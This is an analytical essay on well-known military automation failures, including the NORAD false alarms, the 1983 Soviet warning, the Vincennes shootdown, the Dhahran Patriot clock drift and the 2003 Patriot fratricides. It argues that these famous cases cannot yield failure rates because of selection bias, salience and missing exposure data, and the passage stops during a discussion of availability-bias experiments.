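# The famous cases of military automation failure and the failures that go uncounted

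## Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

Military automation is the use of machines to do work that service members would otherwise do, such as watching for incoming missiles, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, firing weapons, and steering ships. People who write about its failures tend to cite the same few incidents. What can a reader infer from those incidents about military automation in general?

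In 1979 computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip there produced false counts of incoming missiles. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Reports, books and papers cite this small set of famous cases, the canon, again and again.

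Much of that writing treats the famous cases as a guide to what comes next. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, drew lessons for military AI from Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot losses. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) opens with the Tornado case and applies its lesson to AI. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in four US military cases, leading scholars and policymakers have compared the dangers of autonomous military systems to the nuclear close calls of the Cold War.

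Famous cases are useful for some purposes. One documented shootdown is enough to refute a claim that a system cannot shoot down a friendly aircraft, and a good investigation can trace the error from the radar screen to the launch. But famous cases cannot show how often automation fails, because they provide neither a full count of failures, including harmless ones, nor a measure of how much the automation was used.

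### What counts as an automation failure

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort such functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

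Military automation is used for warning, identification, engagement and navigation. A warning system gathers sensor data and analyses them for signs of attack. An identification system sorts radar contacts into friendly, hostile and unknown. Engagement covers the steps around firing. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, lists several that a machine may do: tracking potential targets, cueing them to operators, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to its target. Navigation software steers a ship or aircraft, or shows the crew where they are.

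None of this requires an "autonomous weapon system", which the directive defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A count limited to these weapons would leave out most military automation. It would also depend on a disputed definition, since *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

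An automation failure, then, is an event in which an automated function (warning, identification, engagement or navigation) gave a wrong output or acted wrongly, whether or not harm followed. Four kinds come up most often:

- A false alarm is a report of a threat that is not there, as at NORAD in 1979.
- A missed target is a threat that the system should have caught and did not. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait after radar had failed to detect it, as The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) recounts.
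- A misidentification puts a real object in the wrong class. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea, having taken it for a Houthi missile. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy's investigation cited a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.
- A crash is a collision or loss of control in which automated steering or navigation played a part. The destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died; the Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

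The four kinds differ in how easily anyone notices them. A false alarm alerts the operator, but a missed target leaves no trace unless it hits something. Even then, it counts as an automation failure only if the designers meant the system to detect it.

Attribution, the judgment that the automation caused an event, is harder still. Software engineers often use a narrow test, in which software fails only when the code does not meet its requirements. The Department of Defense's definition of failure is much wider. It includes "perceived" as well as actual loss of function, and its list of causes includes human error, poor human-machine interaction, jamming and decoys. The choice of definition determines whether the deadliest of the famous cases, the Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner, counts as an automation failure. *Machine Failing* recounts that the official investigation found the ship's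 Aegis combat system had given the crew accurate data, while Kania writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner. The shootdown may not count under the narrow test, but it plainly does under one that includes displays that crews misread under stress. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, calls the causes of the Patriot losses a complex mix of human and machine failures, which seems a fair description of many of the famous cases.

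New cases can also be labeled automation failures before their cause is known. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s by mistake. Four days later New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented the loss as a sign of the danger of AI systems. It treated a Patriot battery as the main suspect, although no cause had been established. The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *من سماء الكويت إلى عمق إيران*, relaying CBS News, attributed the loss to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If a pilot misidentified the F-15s by eye, a list of automation failures compiled in that first week would have wrongly included the incident.

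### What people recall and what they could know

Salience bias is giving more weight to vivid or easily recalled events than their frequency warrants. Selection bias is error that arises because the cases one can see differ systematically from those one cannot. Both affect the set of famous cases, and they are easy to confuse because a dramatic incident tends to be both well documented and well remembered. Secrecy, one of the main sources of selection bias here, limits which cases become public, and salience then affects which of those cases people recall.

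Either secrecy or a lack of attention is enough to obscure a failure. The attack at Port Shuaiba was prominent, as the deadliest on US forces in the Iran war, yet the Pentagon released few details for nine months. When the Associated Press obtained the Army's review, censors had blanked out more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages. Conversely, a minor failure can sit in a public accident file for decades without anyone outside the service remembering it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, raises a related worry about databases built from news stories. Public attention to AI pushes the number of reports up, but single incidents may draw less coverage as the systems become routine, which would thin the record even if nobody hid anything.

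The two problems need different remedies. A careful search of the public files can find forgotten failures but not secret ones. Declassifying files would make the secret failures available to search, but would not by itself make people remember them.

Some failures never reach either filter because nobody notices them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model, trained on forest scenes, that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If no one checks the result on the ground, the operators do not know there was a failure to report. It is unclear how much checking goes on. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more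 than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. That is not reassuring, though 10 projects are too few to describe the rest.

Secrecy is not the only thing that keeps cases out of view. Civil aviation has international rules for investigating accidents and publishing the results, yet *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an industry finding that 43% of the commercial accidents of 2018–2023 that a task force had classified had no published final report. The industry bodies blame a lack of investigating capacity and uneven compliance. The task force already knew about these accidents, so the figure does not measure how many go unrecorded, but it does suggest that a policy of openness falls well short of producing a complete record.

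Researchers add another selection effect. *Machine Failing* has no cases from outside the United States because it lacked interviewees and archives there. The famous cases are also mostly American, and only the 1983 alarm happened in a system that was not. This does not show that other countries' automation fails less.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a military's automation fails 505 times over some years, and that five of the failures kill someone and 500 do no harm. Suppose also that a fatal failure has a 90% chance of becoming public and a harmless one a 2% chance. On average, the public then knows of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 fatal failures and 500 × 0.02 = 10 harmless ones. Fatal failures make up about 31% of the known cases but about 1% of all cases.

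A reader who treated the public record as complete would therefore think failures were about 35 times rarer than they are, and each one about 31 times more likely to kill. So even in this simple example, famous cases make automation look too safe in how often it fails and too dangerous in how often a failure kills.

Suppose also that a reader recalls 80% of the known fatal cases and 10% of the known harmless ones. These figures are invented too.

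| | Fatal | Harmless | Fatal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Known to the public | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Known and recalled | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |
| Recalled, if nothing were secret | 4 | 50 | 7% |

The last row shows that if the military opened every file and people's memories stayed as they were, the distortion would shrink a great deal but not go away.

The example starts with the true number of failures and derives the public record. A real reader has only the record and must work back to the true number. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) explains that someone who observes only a count cannot separate the true number of events from the probability that someone reports them. Ten known harmless failures fit equally well with 500 failures and 2% disclosure, 100 failures and 10% disclosure, or 10 failures and full disclosure.

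An incomplete record can still rule out some values. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski, which sets limits on a quantity by assuming the most extreme values for the unseen cases. Suppose the reader of the invented record also knows that 505 failures took place. If every hidden failure was harmless, the fatal share is 4.5 out of 505, or 0.9%. If every hidden failure was fatal, it is 495 out of 505, or 98%. The true share, 1%, lies between these limits, but limits that wide are nearly useless until someone learns more about the hidden cases.

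Fatal failures alone are weak evidence of whether a system is getting safer. Where disclosure of deaths is close to complete, the known deaths are a fair count of deaths, and in the example 4.5 of the 5 fatal failures became public. But five events are very few to judge from, and whether a failure kills anyone often depends on a person's intervention or luck. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* splits the risk into the probability that the system fails and the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. Kania makes much the same point about 1983, when another officer might have trusted the warning system and reported an attack. The machine's error would have been the same either way. Leaving out harmless failures hides how often the machine errs and makes it seem safer than it would be without the people who catch its errors.

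### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of failures would not give a base rate, which is the number of failures, known and unknown, divided by the amount of use. The amount of use is called exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For military automation, exposure might be measured in flight hours, engagements or the number of aircraft a radar tracked. The 505 invented failures amount to a failure rate of about 5% if the automation ran 10,000 times, and about 0.005% if it ran 10 million times.

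The Patriot losses of 2003 are unusual among the famous cases because figures for exposure exist, but the failure rate depends heavily on which figure is used. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents against 12 Patriot engagements in the conflict, or 25%. In one of the three, however, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Without that incident, the two shootdowns come to about a sixth of the engagements. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's figures for the first 30 days, when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and the enemy made nine ballistic missile attacks of the kind Patriot was there to stop. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. Not every sortie passed within a Patriot's range, so the risk per exposed sortie was higher.

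Both fractions are correct. One bears on the chance that a Patriot engagement was against a friendly aircraft, and the other on the chance that a Patriot shot down a given friendly flight. But both come from a campaign that people study because of those losses. A failure rate for the system would also have to include the long periods when Patriot units were deployed without shooting down a friendly aircraft. Counting only the campaign's exposure biases the denominator as well as the numerator.

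For most military systems, there is no public figure for how much they are used, so a failure rate can't be calculated. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) argues that incident data on civilian AI can help explain why systems fail but cannot give the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues add that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much the systems are used and how often a use causes harm. If the number of known military AI incidents doubles next year, a change in any of the three could be the reason.

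Several kinds of evidence could supply the missing numbers. Case reports add a few failures to the numerator, with better detail on causes than any other source. Studies of retelling and judgment help correct for the extra attention that memorable cases get. Warning centre logs may come nearest to a full numerator, because they can include alarms that came to nothing, and the period they cover gives a denominator in time. Accident statistics can give harmful events per flight hour, and friendly-fire statistics can give them as a share of total casualties. Tests and combat records give the number of attempts or engagements. Researchers can use disclosure delays and the overlap between incomplete lists to correct roughly for cases still hidden. Public AI incident databases give a lower bound on the numerator, provided that the entries are automation failures.

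## What the case reports of the famous incidents show

Besides the famous cases already named, writers cite a false missile warning in 1960 and a missed interception in 1991, which makes seven in all. Four were false warnings of missile attack, in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, and killed nobody. The other three happened in combat, in 1988, 1991 and 2003, and killed 321 people in total. Official papers describe most of the seven in detail but sometimes differ on the cause.

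### False warnings of missile attack

In October 1960 a US early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. People soon realised that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, by which time the radar has sent out more pulses, so the equipment can treat the late echo as a prompt one from something much closer. This can happen without any part breaking. Nobody seems to dispute that Thule was an automation failure, since the output was wrong.

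The alarm of 9 November 1979 is harder to explain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote a secret account of it for President Jimmy Carter. Colonel William Odom passed the account to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, whose military assistant he was (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown told Carter that a test scenario of an attack had entered NORAD's live warning display by mistake, and that the staff there could not immediately tell it was false. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw evidence that did not fit a real attack. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the warning satellites showed no launches. Senior officers held an emergency call,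 known as a threat assessment conference, and judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, NORAD had sent up fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president.

How the test data reached the live display is still unclear. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also attributes the failure to a training tape. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. In its account, software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure. *Machine Failing* adds a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The difference matters because the wrong-tape explanation implies one person's carelessness, while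 the others imply a problem with how NORAD had set up its computers, or bad luck. In every version, though, the live display showed an attack that was not happening, so it was an automation failure.

The sources also disagree about how far the response went. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but he was writing to the president, in secret, soon after the event, so his version is probably the better evidence. The difference between his six minutes and the eight in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* matters less, and may only reflect different endpoints.

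The false alarms of June 1980 have the fullest official account, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip failed in the equipment that put NORAD's findings into message form, and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own analysis was correct throughout, but its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

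At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch. The duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but new false warnings soon appeared, first at Strategic Air Command and then at the Pentagon.

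Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were seeing very different things.

Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference triggers its own protective measures, which included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the president's airborne command post had also taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base before an officer told the crew to hold. The cause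 was still unknown at that point, and as a stopgap the command centres kept a secure telephone line open so that a person could override a false warning from the computers.

NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone had known for three days that the system was producing false warnings. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, lists 6 June as the date of a second threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, describes a response below that level. The memorandum is more likely to be right, because Hart and Goldwater's list of such conferences does not include one for 6 June.

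The evidence that the chip was at fault is good but incomplete. Brown told Carter soon afterwards that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. By October, one of the contractors had named the circuit as the cause, and several laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. GAO blamed the lack of software checks on outgoing warning messages. A faulty part could raise an alarm because the test message looked like a warning and nothing compared the messages NORAD sent with the information it had.

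Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly at every step. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true. Crews twice started the engines of nuclear bombers because of a broken chip, but a launch would have needed many more decisions by senior people, and nobody convened the conference that brings in the president. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, objects that the result might have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the alarm or if relations with Moscow had been tenser. That is plausible, but it can't be tested using a report of what did happen.

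The well-known story of the call that woke Brzezinski seems to merge two false alarms, and the call may not belong to the one it usually illustrates. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200, before calling again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also fits June, because a chip that turned zeros into 2s might produce it. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits only November.

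The Soviet alarm of September 1983 has no published inquiry comparable to these, and most of what outsiders know comes from the later recollections of people involved. In the usual account, a satellite warning system showed five American missiles, and Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly begin with so few. The usual explanation is that the system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov's job was to report what the system showed, and a launch would have needed decisions from people above him, who might have had doubts too. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes beyond the evidence in giving the popular version, in which only one doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its own missiles. The wrong output makes this an automation failure, but how close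 it came to starting a war is much less certain.

### The Vincennes and the dispute over its crew

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft, helped classify them and matched weapons to targets. The ship's radar operators mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending as it approached, as an attacker might, but it was climbing. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

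The Navy's Fogarty report found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including altitude readings that showed the aircraft climbing. The report and later congressional hearings attributed the disaster mainly to human error under stress. Investigators also pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which trained people who expect a certain event, here an Iranian air attack, unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that does not fit it.

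Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that the crew's error stemmed from decisions made in the 1970s. The Aegis display gave an aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the change mentally, on paper or on a calculator, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s but did not get it.

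Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which engineers write the requirements first, then design, build and test the software in sequence. Users see the system late, when the design is too expensive to change. Jaffe recalled that RCA would send the Navy a requirements document and the Navy would come back for one meeting of a few hours. The tests that followed were also weak. Congressional auditors found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire real missiles, and that at sea the crews could often guess when and from where a test threat would come. The auditors had done their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have shaped what they found.

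Ding also suggests that the Navy did not find this because military officers, who usually staff boards of inquiry, tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. He counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the 153 pages of the Fogarty report, and none to RCA. These counts show where the investigators looked, but not that they would have found the cause by looking elsewhere.

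Two different design flaws could explain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. The missing indicator may have led operators to misread the altitude, perhaps by mistaking falling range figures for falling altitude. Alternatively, a mix-up of track numbers, the labels the system gives to each aircraft, may have misled them. In Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, which another US ship, the USS Sides, had entered. By the time the Vincennes crew asked about 4474, the number belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

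These explanations support Ding's argument in different ways, and combining them does not make it stronger. If the crew were reading the wrong track, a rate-of-change indicator would have correctly shown that the aircraft on that track was descending, which would have made their mistake more convincing. They would have needed an alert that the track number had changed, which Ding also thinks Aegis should have had. If the crew were reading the right track, Jaffe's indicator might well have saved the airliner. Dotterway's sequence is a reconstruction, and Ding treats it as possible but unproven.

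On either account, the crew had shortcomings of its own. They had little experience of using Aegis under pressure, and a fellow officer said that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. Ding replies that even a well-trained crew could have struggled, and that by the time any crew could train on the system, it was too late to fix the problems they found. This is fair, but it falls well short of showing that a well-trained crew would have fired.

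Judged only by the altitude readings, which were correct, the incident was not an automation failure. It comes closer to being one if Dotterway is right that an automated function changed a target's label without notifying anyone. Most of the disagreement, however, is about responsibility. The Navy's investigators asked who made the wrong judgment on the day, while Ding asks why that judgment was so easy to get wrong, so both answers can be right.

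### The missile that Patriot missed at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery should have intercepted it. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error in the software that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart.

The error is a piece of arithmetic. Published accounts of the fault describe a computer that counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has no exact form in decimals. The computer kept the number in a 24-bit register, which held 23 binary places after the point and cut off the rest. The stored value was therefore

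838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

which is too small by about 0.0000000954. That is a tiny error per tick, but the ticks accumulate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds or 3,600,000 ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After detecting a missile, Patriot predicts where it will be next and searches a small window around that point. The clock was off by 0.34 seconds, in which time a Scud, travelling at roughly 1,700 metres a second, covers nearly 600 metres. The window was therefore in the wrong place, the second search found nothing, and the battery did not fire.

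The same calculation shows why the fault was easy to tolerate for so long. After eight hours the drift is under 0.03 seconds, which amounts to an error of less than 50 metres. A crew that restarted its battery's computer every day would not have noticed much.

Technical specialists knew about the problem and had written a patch, but they did not treat the patch as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run a Patriot for so long without a reboot. Ding uses this as evidence against the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, fast-moving systems will inevitably break down in ways that nobody can foresee. He argues that closer contact between the soldiers and the programmers would have corrected the mistaken assumption about how soldiers would use the system.

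Dhahran is the clearest automation failure of the three combat cases. An automated function gave a wrong result for a reason anyone can check with a calculator, and the crew made no bad decision that the Army could blame instead. In both Dhahran and the Vincennes case, the designers made wrong assumptions about how operators would behave.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

Twelve years later, Patriot systems made the opposite error and targeted friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a US battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery but caused no casualties. About a week after that, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

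Automation had a part in all three. In the F/A-18 case, pulses from Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft produced "ghost tracks", which are false ballistic missile trajectories. This unexpected interaction between machines is the part of the story that best fits the theory of normal accidents. Ghost tracks did not contribute to the other two events, which had more to do with identification friend or foe, the equipment that sends an aircraft a coded query and checks for the right reply. Patriot could also misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Testers had found this flaw before the war, but nobody had corrected it, and the Army had left it out of operator training.

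Official investigations found several causes. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly. The same weakness had appeared in training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control over the battery's functions. The British Ministry of Defence found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

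John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied how people work with Patriot for more than 35 years. He is often cited on the danger that operators will trust an automated system too much, and the Patriot crews of 2003 were inexperienced and did rely heavily on the system's output. But *Machine Failing*, drawing on Hawley's research and interviews, attributes that trust to how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, built Patriot. Its automatic modes handled ordinary situations and left unusual ones to the operator, and nobody tested whether operators could manage those until the design was almost finished. Hawley had criticised an early version of the controls as so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army fielded that version anyway because it had already spent the money.

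After the shootdowns, the laboratory began studying how alert and disciplined Patriot operators were. The researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of the system's development, and warned against blaming the operators too much. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent failings to choices made years before the war by the people who conceived, programmed and tested Patriot, and by the trainers and commanders of the units that used it. Ding quotes this list to support his theory about acquisition, but it supports him only in part, because trainers and unit commanders are not part of software development and make many of their decisions after a system is in use.

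These accounts disagree about whether a more sceptical crew would have held its fire. The task force's recommendation assumes that operators with more control would make better decisions. Ding doubts this because even an experienced crew has little to go on when it has a minute to decide and unreliable identification data. He is probably right about the time, but the anti-radiation flaw is evidence that better training could have helped. A crew that knew Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft as missiles would have had at least one reason to question the classification on its screen.

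Nobody seriously disputes that the system misidentified the aircraft in the two fatal shootdowns, so both count as automation failures. The F-16 incident is harder to classify. The Patriot battery wrongly locked on to a friendly aircraft, but the pilot was the one who fired, in defense against a radar he had reason to fear. Pilots had complained for some time about how often Patriot radars locked on to them.

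### Mostly American, mostly Cold War

People often describe the famous cases as mostly American and mostly from the Cold War. The table lists the seven cases and the country that operated each system.

| Year | Country | System | Deaths | Attribution to the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | United States | Missile-warning radar, Thule | 0 | Agreed |
| 1979 | United States | NORAD warning computers | 0 | Agreed that the display was wrong; disputed how the test data reached it |
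| 1980 | United States | NORAD message equipment | 0 | Agreed |
| 1983 | Soviet Union | Warning satellites | 0 | Agreed, on thin public evidence |
| 1988 | United States | Aegis, USS Vincennes | 290 | Disputed |
| 1991 | United States | Patriot, Dhahran | 28 | Agreed |
| 2003 | United States | Patriot, Iraq | 3 | Agreed that identification failed; disputed how far to blame the crews |

The famous incidents are all American except the Soviet alarm of 1983. NORAD is a joint command with Canada, but the computers and the nuclear forces that reacted to them were American.

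The claim that the famous cases come mostly from the Cold War is weaker. Five of the seven do on the usual dating, which puts the 1991 and 2003 cases after it, although the Soviet Union still existed when the Scud hit Dhahran. But the Vincennes was in the Gulf to deal with Iran, and its crew feared an Iranian attack, so only four cases came out of the confrontation between the superpowers. Nobody died in those four. All 321 deaths happened in fighting with Iran or Iraq, and the victims in the two deadliest cases were in a civilian airliner and a barracks.

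In the four Cold War alarms, people recognised in time that the machine was wrong, and these cases have become the standard evidence that a human in the loop will catch the error. The combat cases are evidence against this. At Dhahran there was no alarm for a human to question, and on the Vincennes the crew, not the machine, made the error.

### Causes without frequencies

The reports suggest why some people caught the error and others did not. In 1979 and 1980 the command posts received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, as well as NORAD's processed version, and officers could see that the two disagreed. They also had several minutes to respond. The Patriot crews had about one minute and relied on a classification that was wrong. Hart and Goldwater report that after June 1980 Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct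 sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bomber crews. Until then, he had orders to alert them on any indication of attack.

A good report can identify the faulty chip, missing indicator or rounding error, so that an engineer knows what to change. It can also reveal a problem that did no harm this time. Hart and Goldwater noticed that an air of confusion had followed the June alarm, and asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if it had come after a burst of bad data.

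The fixes have a narrow reach, however. After November 1979 Brown assured Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of another such incident by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. GAO later reported that NORAD had also built a separate test centre for $16 million. These steps dealt only with test data in the live system, and when a chip failed seven months later, NORAD's computers sent out false warnings again. Brown's assurance was correct for incidents like the one in November 1979, but it did not cover false alarms in general.

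The reports also cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody chose the cases to be typical. On 3 October 1979, five weeks before the famous alarm, the Pentagon's command centre phoned Odom at four in the morning to say that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he later told Brzezinski the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. A radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system had classified it as a launch. This failure was as real as the one in November and at least as frightening for Odom, yet it rarely appears among the famous cases.

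People inside the government thought there were many more. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. NORAD could not have given him a count of the ones caused by faulty equipment, because it kept no record of them until June 1980. Odom dismissed the Soviet complaint about the November alarm, telling Brzezinski in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that it was the opening of a propaganda campaign. The inquiry into the alarm contained nothing that could settle whether Shulman was right.

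Ding's theory has the same limit. He examines three accidents (the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain) and finds that waterfall development contributed to each. His one contrasting case is the software the US Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had built it in short cycles with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. A larger problem is that he also describes the waterfall method as typical of military software, so it must have been used for many systems that have never had a famous accident. His interviews and documents make a good case that the method contributed to these disasters, but to show that it makes disasters more likely, he would need the number of accidents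 and the hours of use for software built each way.

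## How a few cases came to be retold

None of the case reports includes a frequency, but people who keep encountering the same few incidents still form an impression of how common such failures are. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people form such impressions, and their experiments help explain why readers take famous cases for typical ones. The experiments are less useful for explaining why specialists keep choosing the same incidents. The specialists' own writing is better evidence for that.

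### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This usually works, because people meet common things more often and remember them better. It goes wrong when something else, such as fame, makes the examples easy to remember.

One of their experiments tested the effect of fame. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names. In some recordings, 19 of the names belonged to famous women and 20 to less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. Afterwards, 86 participants wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

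But the groups differed by only one name. Hardly anyone can tell 19 from 20 without counting, so even a small effect of fame could change which group seemed larger. The experiment does not show that fame could make five failures seem more numerous than 500.

In a better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. In English all five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 thought that most of them were more common in first place. The usual explanation is that words beginning with K come to mind more easily than words with K as the third letter.

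But Tversky and Kahneman had picked those letters because, unlike most consonants, they are more common in third place. Someone who assumes that a consonant is more common in first place will usually be right, but the experiment included only exceptions. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) repeated the test in German with a wider set of letters and found that people's estimates roughly followed the true proportions, with no general bias towards the first position. The original result shows that people can misjudge frequency, but not how often they do.

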